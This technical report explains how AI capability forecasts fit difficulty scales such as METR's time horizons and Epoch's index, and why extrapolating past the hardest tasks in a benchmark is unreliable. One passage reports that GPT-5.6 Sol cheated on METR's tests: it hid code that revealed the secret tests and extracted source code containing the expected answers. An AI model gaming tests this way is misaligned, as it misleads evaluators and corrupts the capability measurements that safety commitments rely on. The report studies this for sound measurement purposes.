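# Forecasting AI capability beyond the hardest tasks in a benchmark

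## What a difficulty scale is and why forecasts use one

A forecast of AI capability estimates when AI systems will first manage some kind of work they cannot yet do, such as a software project that takes a skilled programmer a month. Many of these forecasts use a difficulty scale, which places both the systems and the tasks used to test them on a single line of numbers. Forecasters fit the scale to results on a few hundred tasks and track how far the best systems move up it each year. Then they extend it past the hardest task in the set, to where they believe the month-long project lies. The results also matter outside research. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that many leading AI developers have committed to basing their safety measures on what tests show their systems can do.

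In this report, a "system" is an AI model together with the tools and instructions that testers give it. The same model with better tools can pass tasks it used to fail.

### Benchmarks and pass rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A task is one problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a broken program that a system has to repair. Most benchmarks relevant here count each attempt as passed or failed, and a system's pass rate is the share of attempts it passes. Testers often let a system try each task several times, since it may pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

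Pass rates are easy to report, but a forecaster can do surprisingly little with them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give an example from each end of the range. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. WinoGrande is a test of common-sense reasoning about short sentences, and two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would both be likely to ace it. In neither case does the score register a real difference between two systems. (The ends of the range are not always exactly 0% and 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can hold even a perfect system below full marks.)

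A benchmark is informative only while systems score in the middle of its range, and they often pass through the middle within months. Scores on some well-known benchmarks also start low by design because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, the makers filtered out questions that the best systems of the day could already answer. A low starting score on such a benchmark is therefore little help in predicting how soon scores will rise.

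A forecaster who wants a trend over six years therefore needs many benchmarks, but can't simply join their scores into one series. A score of 40% on an easy benchmark reflects less capability than 40% on a hard one.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Schoolteachers have the same problem. Suppose three pupils each try fifty sums of four kinds, and the teacher counts the correct answers (the numbers are invented):

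| Pupil | Adding two-digit numbers | Multiplying two-digit numbers | Adding fractions | Cube roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 44 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Carla | 49 | 44 | 25 | 0 |

If the teacher had given Ana only the additions and Carla only the fractions, both would have scored 50% and looked equal, although the table shows they are not. A compact way to describe the table is to give each pupil a number for ability and each kind of sum a number for difficulty, on the same scale. A pupil whose ability equals a sum's difficulty gets it right half the time. Ana's ability is 1, Ben's is 3 and Carla's is 5. The difficulty is 1 for additions, 3 for multiplications and 5 for fractions. These six numbers are enough to reproduce the first three columns.

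They would also hold if much of the table were missing. If Ana had tried only additions and Carla only fractions, Ben's results on both would still give the distance between the two girls. He is two units above the additions and two units below the fractions, so Carla is four units above Ana. Researchers can use this kind of overlap to compare AI systems that never took the same test.

The rule that turns the numbers into pass rates is the logistic success curve. In words, the chance of passing depends on how far ability lies above or below difficulty, and it follows an S-shaped curve that is steep where the two are level and flat at both ends. As a formula:

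$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(A - D)}}$$

$A$ is the ability of the pupil or system, $D$ is the difficulty of the task, and $k$ is a slope that sets how sharply the task separates those above its difficulty from those below it. With $k = 1$, as in the table, a pupil whose ability equals a sum's difficulty passes 50% of the time, a pupil two units above it 88%, and a pupil four units above it 98%. The probability of passing depends on ability and difficulty only through $A - D$, so adding ten to every number on the scale would leave it unchanged. The zero point and the size of the unit are both conventions.

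The flat ends of the curve explain the trouble with FrontierMath and WinoGrande. Gaining one unit of ability raises the pass rate from 50% to 73% for a pupil whose ability matches a sum's difficulty, but only from 0.7% to 1.8% for a pupil five units below it. The first change is easy to notice, but the second is hard to detect in fifty attempts. The cube roots are in the flat part for all three pupils, so a difficulty of 10 or 50 would produce the same column of zeros.

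Educational testers call this method item response theory, where an "item" is a single test question. It underlies the GRE and GMAT, the American admission tests for graduate and business schools (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*). In its usual form, the fit uses the record of right and wrong answers to estimate three things together: each test taker's ability, each item's difficulty, and each item's slope, which testers call discrimination. An item that everybody passes or everybody fails doesn't help tell test takers apart. To measure how much of a typical test is redundant, Rivera and colleagues ran 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions about safety-related behavior. They found that 75 well-chosen questions recovered three broad trait estimates to within about 5% of a standard deviation.

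A difficulty scale is useful to forecasters because it measures how far apart systems and tasks are. Pass rates on a benchmark can show that one system is better than another, but not whether the gap is as large as last year's or how many more such gaps remain before a harder task comes within reach. Forecasters need that information to estimate a date. The distances are valid only if the assumed curve is roughly right and a single number describes a system fairly well.

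### The two scales most used for AI forecasts

The research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures difficulty in human working time. Kwa and colleagues, who developed its method, timed skilled professionals on software tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes 8 hours. For each system, they then fit a curve of success rate against task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula above still applies, with ability as the logarithm of the system's horizon $h$ and difficulty as the logarithm of the task's length $t$. The method takes difficulty directly from the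 human times, whereas standard item response theory estimates it from the systems' successes and failures. Using human times this way is a strong assumption, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI.

The same curve yields horizons at other levels of reliability. In the derivation that METR (2026) gives, the 80% horizon is

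$$h_{80} = h_{50} \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/k}$$

so with a slope of 1, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the system can work on its own. Systems usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than a person would. The even chance of success at that length is an overall rate, and the chance on individual tasks varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they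 are self-contained and automatically scored, so the horizon for other kinds of work could differ by orders of magnitude.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, does not require data on how long tasks take people. Ho and colleagues, who set out its method, collected 1,324 published and in-house scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks and fitted the logistic curve to all of them together. The fit gives each benchmark as a whole a difficulty, which is the ability at which a system would score 50% on it, and a slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary. Because enough systems appear on several benchmarks, the fit can place easy old benchmarks and hard new ones on the same scale. In the paper's units, WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 by convention, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5 in its "high" setting has an ability of 2.65.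 The public index uses the same method with rescaled numbers. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a system can do and say they chose one for simplicity. Claude models, for example, do better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

The two scales agree fairly well where both have data. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their ability estimates to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and it accounted for 85% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$). Forecasters use such a line to convert between the scales, because an index score is easy to extrapolate and a time horizon is easier to picture. Both scales are still in use, and METR relied on the Epoch index in a November 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

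### From the scale to a date

A forecast built on either scale has four linked steps. Kwa and colleagues' forecast for month-long software tasks illustrates all four.

1. Fit the scale. They estimated a time horizon for each system from its results on 170 tasks. OpenAI's o3, the best system they tested, came out at about 110 minutes.
2. Find the trend in ability. They plotted the horizons of leading systems against release dates from 2019 to 2025 and found a doubling about every 207 days.
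3. Place the target on the scale. The target is the harder task or kind of work whose arrival the forecast is about. A working month is about 167 hours, and since METR's scale is denominated in human time, they put the target at 167 hours.
4. Read off a date. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at that pace. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, that leads to the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from the trend line, which ran below o3, and their central estimate was mid-2029.

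How far to trust each link depends on the tested range, the span of difficulty within which some systems pass and some fail. A measurement needs both outcomes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR brackets a system's ability between tasks it can solve and tasks it can't. Fitting the scale and finding the past trend both use results from inside this range, though the newest systems may be close to its upper edge.

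Placing the target on the scale and forecasting when AI will reach it both require extrapolating beyond the measured tasks. The longest task in Kwa and colleagues' suite took about 30 hours, and a month-long project is more than five times as long. Placing that project on the scale required assuming that the time a task takes humans still tracks its difficulty for AI at that length. Forecasting the date also requires assuming that ability will keep growing at the same pace at difficulties where nobody has yet measured a system. Placing the target is harder on the Epoch index, because none of its benchmarks consists of month-long projects and a forecaster has to convert from time horizons or guess.

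Disputes over particular forecasts are often about one of these links. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam cites usage data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He mainly objects to placing messy real work on a scale built from tidy tasks, though he also disputes the pace of growth.

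The central problem is that targets worth forecasting are usually harder than anything a system has yet passed. When every system fails a task, the results show that it is too hard for them but not by how much, so the target's place on the scale has to come from something other than the systems' test results. Even the position of today's best systems can become uncertain as they approach the benchmark's hardest tasks. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it could put the horizon only at "at least 16 hours", and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it then had. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's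 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

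## Fitting the scale to a finite set of tasks

METR calculates every time horizon the same way, from the few minutes of the original GPT-4 to the "at least 16 hours" of Claude Mythos Preview. The calculation is fairly robust when a system passes some tasks and fails others over a wide span of lengths. It becomes fragile when the horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite, where statistical choices that made little difference for shorter horizons can change the result by several hours.

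### From human times to a horizon

The suite behind those figures, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) that take a person a few seconds each, 157 are longer software tasks from HCAST, and five are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of 8 hours.

Kwa and colleagues timed professionals and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person 2 hours and another 8 counts as 4 hours long. In the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Where no usable human time exists, METR relies on an estimate by a researcher or an expert. The times also describe people who are new to the material. On a small set of jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people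 who maintain the code.

Each system then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is based on human performance. For RE-Bench, it is the average score people reached in 7 to 9 hours.

The next step is to draw a success curve through these results. With $h$ for the system's 50% horizon, $t$ for the task's length and $\beta$ for the slope, METR's formula comes to

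$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Only $h$ and $\beta$ are unknown, and METR estimates them for each system separately, so adding a new system leaves the other horizons alone. The fit picks the pair of values under which the observed passes and failures would have been most probable. In symbols, it maximizes

$$\sum_t w_t\left[S_t \ln P_t + (1-S_t)\ln(1-P_t)\right]$$

where $S_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that the system passed, $P_t$ is the share the curve predicts and $w_t$ is the task's weight.

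This rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the curve predicts 60% on a task and the system passes 50% of the time, the task's term in the sum (before weighting) is 0.02 lower than it would be with a perfect prediction. If the curve predicts 99.9% and the system passes 90% of the time, the term is 0.37 lower, about eighteen times as much, though both predictions are off by about ten percentage points. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore change the whole fitted curve.

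METR weights the tasks to limit the influence of near-duplicates. The tasks come in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar problems, and each task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the collected data as a stand-in for all the data that testers might have collected. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons gives the 95% interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes and the interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR collected, but METR calculates it as if the human times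 were exact and the shape of the curve were correct.

### One horizon with two slopes

Consider a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its predicted success at other lengths depends on the slope:

| Task length | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |
| 167 hours | 17% | 7% |

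The 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 3 hours with a slope of 1. The suite has many tasks near those lengths, so results on them can help distinguish the two slopes. For a 167-hour task, about a month of work, the curves predict success rates of 17% and 7%, respectively. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its results can't test either prediction.

The test would be weak even with 30-hour tasks. If each task yields one clear pass or failure, it would take about 140 unrelated tasks of that length to distinguish a 37% success rate from a 29% one by the usual standard of two standard errors.

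A slope of 0.6 is realistic for the example. METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply almost exactly that slope, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The difference grows for a forecaster who needs a higher success rate. To pass a month-long task 80% of the time, a system would need a 50% horizon of 668 hours with a slope of 1, or about 1,680 hours with a slope of 0.6.

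### How few long tasks there are

Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people 8 hours or more. When it released the suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. It later compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 6 hours or 40.

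The previous version of the suite had even fewer tasks, 170 in all, of which 14 took 8 hours or more. Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals for strong systems. The upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new suite also changed the estimates for the same systems. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the change of tasks and random variation between runs, and less to a simultaneous move to new testing software.

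The horizon of Opus 4.6, released a few months after Opus 4.5, was already harder to estimate. Lee gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours, and the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. The upper end can be that high because some of the bootstrap's random draws leave out most of the long tasks that the system failed. With so few failures on long tasks, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until well past 30 hours. If a system passed every attempt at every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite.

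### Why small choices move a strong system's horizon

Suppose a tester knows only that a system passes 92% of one-hour tasks. The curve through that point crosses 50% at 12 hours if the slope is 1, and at 63 hours if the slope is 0.6. For a system in the middle of the suite, many failures on longer tasks would determine the crossing point. A system near the top has few such failures, so a small change in slope moves the crossing point a long way.

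In March 2026 METR published checks on how much its choices affected the results, mostly for Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. One problem was a mistake in the fit, which until early that month had included a penalty on steep slopes. Such penalties are commonly used to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but this one was strong enough to make every curve a little too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The penalty had made the horizons of weak systems too short, because most of their results are on tasks longer than their horizon, and a curve that is too shallow then crosses 50% too early.

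Failures on very short tasks can substantially change the estimated horizon. AI systems occasionally fail problems that should be trivial for them, and because the logistic curve allows for almost no such failures, fitting them flattens the whole curve. To measure the effect, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could be steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. By the formula, the steeper curve gives about a 6% chance of success on the 167-hour task, which is a month of work, while the original gives 17%. Among the systems METR checked, only Opus 4.6 had its 50% horizon substantially reduced by this change. METR's explanation is that this model was closest to the edge of the suite.

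METR also tried other curves. Some allow for failures on easy tasks, for instance by capping the chance of success at 99.5%. Others, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, assume no formula. Across these curves, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The horizons for most other systems varied less.

To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with a single slope for all systems did best. METR thinks the noise added by estimating a slope for each system outweighs the benefit. With the common slope, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Testing on left-out families is a sensible way to choose a curve for tasks of up to 30 hours, but it can't show which curve is right at 167 hours, because none of those families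 contains a task that long.

The next check was for leaks, since about 15% of the tasks are public and a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. Using only the private tasks changes most systems' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had passed 0 to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100%. METR thinks the scores are genuine, because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. If so, the check shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate, since four or five 8-hour tasks account for most of a difference of almost five hours.

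METR is least confident about its check for errors in the task lengths. In any list of noisy measurements, the largest values are more likely to be too high than too low, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their listed times. A system that passes them gets credit for longer work than it did. To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed as the error grew, and extended that relation backwards to the point of no error. (Statisticians call this SIMEX, for simulation and extrapolation.) The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction is rough. When METR added about as much error as the lengths probably already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%.

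| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit after the March 2026 correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope for all systems | a little over 8 h |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Nearly all of METR's checks lower the estimate, but a reanalysis of the human times found an effect in the opposite direction, so the true horizon is not necessarily well below 12 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages. The correction raised horizons by 28 to 47%, probably because the people who would have taken longest are also the most likely to give up, so averaging only the successes underestimates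 how long tasks take people.

ErnestScribbler also calculated what would happen if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. Horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias was not tested for lack of data. If stronger people took on the harder tasks, the listed times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easier ones.

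METR points out that its alternative estimates generally stay inside the published interval, and it regards the selection of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any of the choices above. The interval for Opus 4.6 does seem wide enough to contain all the alternative estimates. But these choices still matter to a forecaster who extrapolates from the central estimate, because starting from 12 hours instead of 6 shifts the forecast by one doubling, even if the assumed trend is the same.

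### The latest readings

METR reached the limit of the method with Claude Mythos Preview. The suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, too few to distinguish well between long horizons. Suppose that all five took 20 hours and that a system passed at least four of them. A system with a 20-hour horizon would do that well about 19% of the time, and one with a 100-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would do so about 58% of the time. The result would favor the longer horizon by odds of only three to one, although the two horizons are more than two doublings apart.

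*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* shows the same weakness more drastically with a different set of tasks. It estimates the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). On the short-answer tasks, the estimate was 150 minutes. When the analysts added made-up longer tasks to the data, it fell to around 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which performance did not vary from question to question brought it to 9.2 minutes. Astra's answers were the same in all three cases. The analysts offer these figures as illustrations and say that a meaningful horizon is hard to compute with their current benchmark.

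The difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was deciding what counts as a pass. METR (2026) began testing it on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same standard setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

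A tester can treat an attempt in which the system cheated in three ways, each of which produces a different time horizon. A tester who counts it as a failure assumes that the system could not have solved the task honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting it as a pass gives the system credit for work it didn't do. A tester who drops it assumes that the system would have done about as well on that task as on others of similar length. METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. The bootstrap interval does not include this uncertainty, because it comes from resampling attempts that have already been scored.

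METR's newest update, from November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, systems had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Longer tasks should relieve the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale. Open-ended tasks raise a new problem for the fit, because somebody has to judge whether each result is a pass or a failure before it can be entered into the formula. The 30-hour limit and the sensitivity checks above apply to Time Horizon 1.1 and may not hold for the new suite.

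### Epoch's fit

Epoch estimates ability and difficulty together from benchmark scores, using the same logistic curve. In the notation of Ho and colleagues, it is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the ability of system $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ belongs to the benchmark, whereas METR gives each system its own.

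With 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, there are 255 numbers to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per number. About four-fifths of the table of systems and benchmarks is empty. To keep enough overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped every system with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues then used least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Under this rule, predicting 99.9% when the actual score is 90% counts about as much as predicting 60% when it is 50%, so odd failures on easy material affect the fit much less than they do in METR's. They also added a small penalty on large parameter values. Such a penalty is useful when nearly all the scores on a benchmark are very low, because without it the estimated difficulty could keep rising with hardly any effect on the fit. But the estimate then partly reflects the strength of the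 penalty. METR's accidental penalty had the same effect on its estimates for strong systems.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and so is its unit, since doubling every $C$ and $D$ while halving every $\alpha$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix both by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's ability of 1.60 then corresponds to a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 to 93%. These conventions also make it easier to compare fits with more or less data, which matters because Epoch estimates everything jointly, so new scores can shift the estimated abilities of systems that nobody has retested.

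The formula fits benchmarks with many scores better than those with few. The average $R^2$ between predicted and actual scores is 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each ability or difficulty by measuring how far they could move it before the total error of the fit rose by 5%. The newest and hardest benchmarks have much wider error bars by this measure, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are somewhat too high.

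These error bars show how uncertain an estimate is given the existing scores. They don't show how much it might change with a different choice of benchmarks, whereas METR's bootstrap tries to capture the equivalent uncertainty for tasks. An Epoch error bar and a METR interval of similar width therefore don't express the same degree of confidence.

### Few systems and many tasks

A forecaster might combine the two approaches and estimate each task's difficulty from the systems' results. Item response theory does this in principle, but its standard tools come from human testing. AI benchmarks have fewer test takers and far more questions than human tests. The standard tools also work best when ability follows a bell curve, whereas AI systems may fall into clusters, for instance when several are versions of one model.

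Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined how much damage this does. They simulated results using realistic question difficulties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They then checked how well four estimation methods recovered those values in 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable results, both for individual questions and for the ranking of systems, when there were few systems or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

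Both main AI scales avoid the worst of this problem. METR has just two numbers to estimate per system, but only because it assumes that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty. Epoch treats a whole benchmark as one question, which leaves it with more systems than questions but no information about individual tasks.

Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data combines human times with item response theory, for 26 systems and 228 tasks, and predicts held-out results better than METR's own fit. Fithian also provides diagnostic plots and recommends reading them alongside any horizon estimate, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. With so few systems, the estimates for the hardest tasks still rest on very little data. If only the strongest system ever passes a task, the systems' results determine the task's estimated difficulty mainly relative to that system's ability, which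 the suite measures least precisely.

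## What a task that every system fails can show

When every system fails a task, the results are evidence that it is hard, but they don't place it on the difficulty scale even loosely, as they would if only the strongest system had passed. Every difficulty above a certain level explains the failures about equally well. Depending on the task's actual difficulty, systems might first pass it in a year or two or only after decades.

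### Why failures set no upper limit

The reasoning has four steps and uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results if the task has a particular difficulty.

1. The harder a task is, the more likely a given system is to fail it.
2. The probability that several systems all fail therefore also rises with the assumed difficulty. If the attempts are independent, it is the product of the separate failure probabilities, and each of those is rising.
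3. At very high difficulties each system is almost certain to fail, so the likelihood approaches 1. It never turns down on the way, because only a pass would become less probable as difficulty rises.
4. Low difficulties are therefore implausible, but no difficulty is too high to fit the results. Since the likelihood has no peak, there is no finite best estimate either.

Suppose four systems with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 each try a task once and fail, and the success curve has a slope of 1. Suppose also that the best system's ability grows by one unit a year. The last column gives the time until the best system has a 50% chance of passing.

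| Assumed difficulty | Probability that all four fail | Wait for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.05 | none |
| 3 | 0.31 | none |
| 5 | 0.82 | 2 years |
| 8 | 0.99 | 5 years |
| 20 | 1.00 | 17 years |

Difficulties of 5 and 20 imply waits that differ by 15 years, but the results favor 20 over 5 by odds of only 1.2 to 1. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely before the test should now put 55% on 20 and 45% on 5.

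The failures set a lower limit on the task's difficulty. If the difficulty were below 1.7, all four systems would fail together less than 5% of the time, so by the usual standard a forecaster can reject those values. This limit is well below the best system's ability of 3 because a system fails half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, which makes one failed attempt weak evidence that a task is beyond it. The weakest system's failure adds even less, because it would probably have failed even if the task were easier. Four failures by systems of ability 3 would raise the limit to 2.9. More failures, including repeated attempts by the same system, would raise it further but could never set an upper limit.

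A single pass would. In the logistic case, the logarithm of the likelihood $L$ changes with difficulty at the rate

$$\frac{d \ln L}{dD} = k\left(\sum_i P_i(D) - n\right)$$

where $P_i(D)$ is the chance that system $i$ passes and $n$ is the number of passes observed. With no passes, the rate is positive at every difficulty, however small it becomes. With one pass, the likelihood peaks where the expected number of passes is exactly one. If any one of the four systems had passed, the best estimate would have been 2.9.

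The conclusion holds for any success curve that falls as difficulty rises, not only the logistic. On a multiple-choice question with four options, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, the likelihood of four failures levels off at 0.32 instead of 1, but it still never falls as difficulty rises. The assumption that the systems fail independently matters mainly for the lower limit. If all four failed for the same reason, such as a missing tool, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

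Hernández-Orallo (2026) writes in *Artificiality's First Exam* that methods such as item response theory "cannot anticipate the difficulty of an item that has not been solved yet."

Open mathematical problems show the effect. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. To pass, a system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two of the problems (3%). Since the set was drawn up, people or AI systems have solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). A mathematician might have guessed in August which ones were close to being solved, but would have needed to know more than that all 68 were open.

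### What statistical software does with such a task

Statisticians call this problem separation. It can occur in logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of inputs. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, worked out when it happens. According to the summary in *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, finite best estimates exist if and only if no weighted combination of the inputs separates the yeses from the noes. In a fit that gives each task its own difficulty, a task that every system fails violates this condition, because knowing that a system attempted that task is enough to predict failure. *The HPLOGISTIC Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, warns that the maximum of the likelihood may then lie "on the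 boundary of the parameter space, at infinity."

A program that doesn't check for separation may still print a number. It searches for the best estimate in steps and stops when a step barely improves the fit. With one common search method, each step in the four-system example would eventually add about one unit of difficulty. Making the stopping rule a hundred times stricter would add four or five units to the estimate, and so four or five years to the forecast, with no new information about the task.

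An analyst who notices the problem can drop the task, add a penalty or impose a prior. A penalty on large values stops the estimate at the point where raising it further would increase the penalty more than it would improve the fit. A prior is a probability distribution for the difficulty that the analyst chooses before looking at the results. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared difficulty gives the same estimate as a bell-shaped prior centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.2.

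Several of these fixes are standard. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* describes Firth's method, a penalty that always gives finite estimates and is equivalent to a particular prior. *Evaluation of logistic regression models and effect of covariates* describes a Cauchy prior with center 0 and scale 2.5, which has much heavier tails than a bell curve. The table applies these and some simpler choices to the same four failures, treating the systems' abilities and the slope as known.

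| Choice | Estimated difficulty | Wait for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.1 × difficulty squared | 3.4 | 0.4 years |
| Penalty of 0.01 × difficulty squared | 5.6 | 2.6 years |
| Penalty of 0.001 × difficulty squared | 7.6 | 4.6 years |
| Firth's method | 4.3 | 1.3 years |
| Cauchy prior, most probable value | 4.3 | 1.3 years |
| Cauchy prior, median | 7.7 | 4.7 years |
| All difficulties from 0 to 20 equally likely, median | 12 | 9 years |
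| All difficulties from 0 to 100 equally likely, median | 52 | 49 years |

Every row uses the same results from the systems, so the differences between rows come entirely from the analyst's choice of prior. The analyst also has to choose how to summarize the resulting distribution. With the Cauchy prior, the most probable difficulty is 4.3, the median is 7.7, and the average is infinite because the failures leave the prior's heavy upper tail in place.

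These methods work well for their usual purpose. Someone who compares patients with healthy people generally wants stable estimates and good predictions for people like those in the study. The AI equivalent would be predicting how the four tested systems would do on another attempt. Whether the difficulty is 8 or 20 makes little difference to that prediction, because the best system's chance of passing is 0.7% at 8 and practically zero at 20. But a forecaster is asking about much stronger systems, for which the two difficulties lead to very different predictions.

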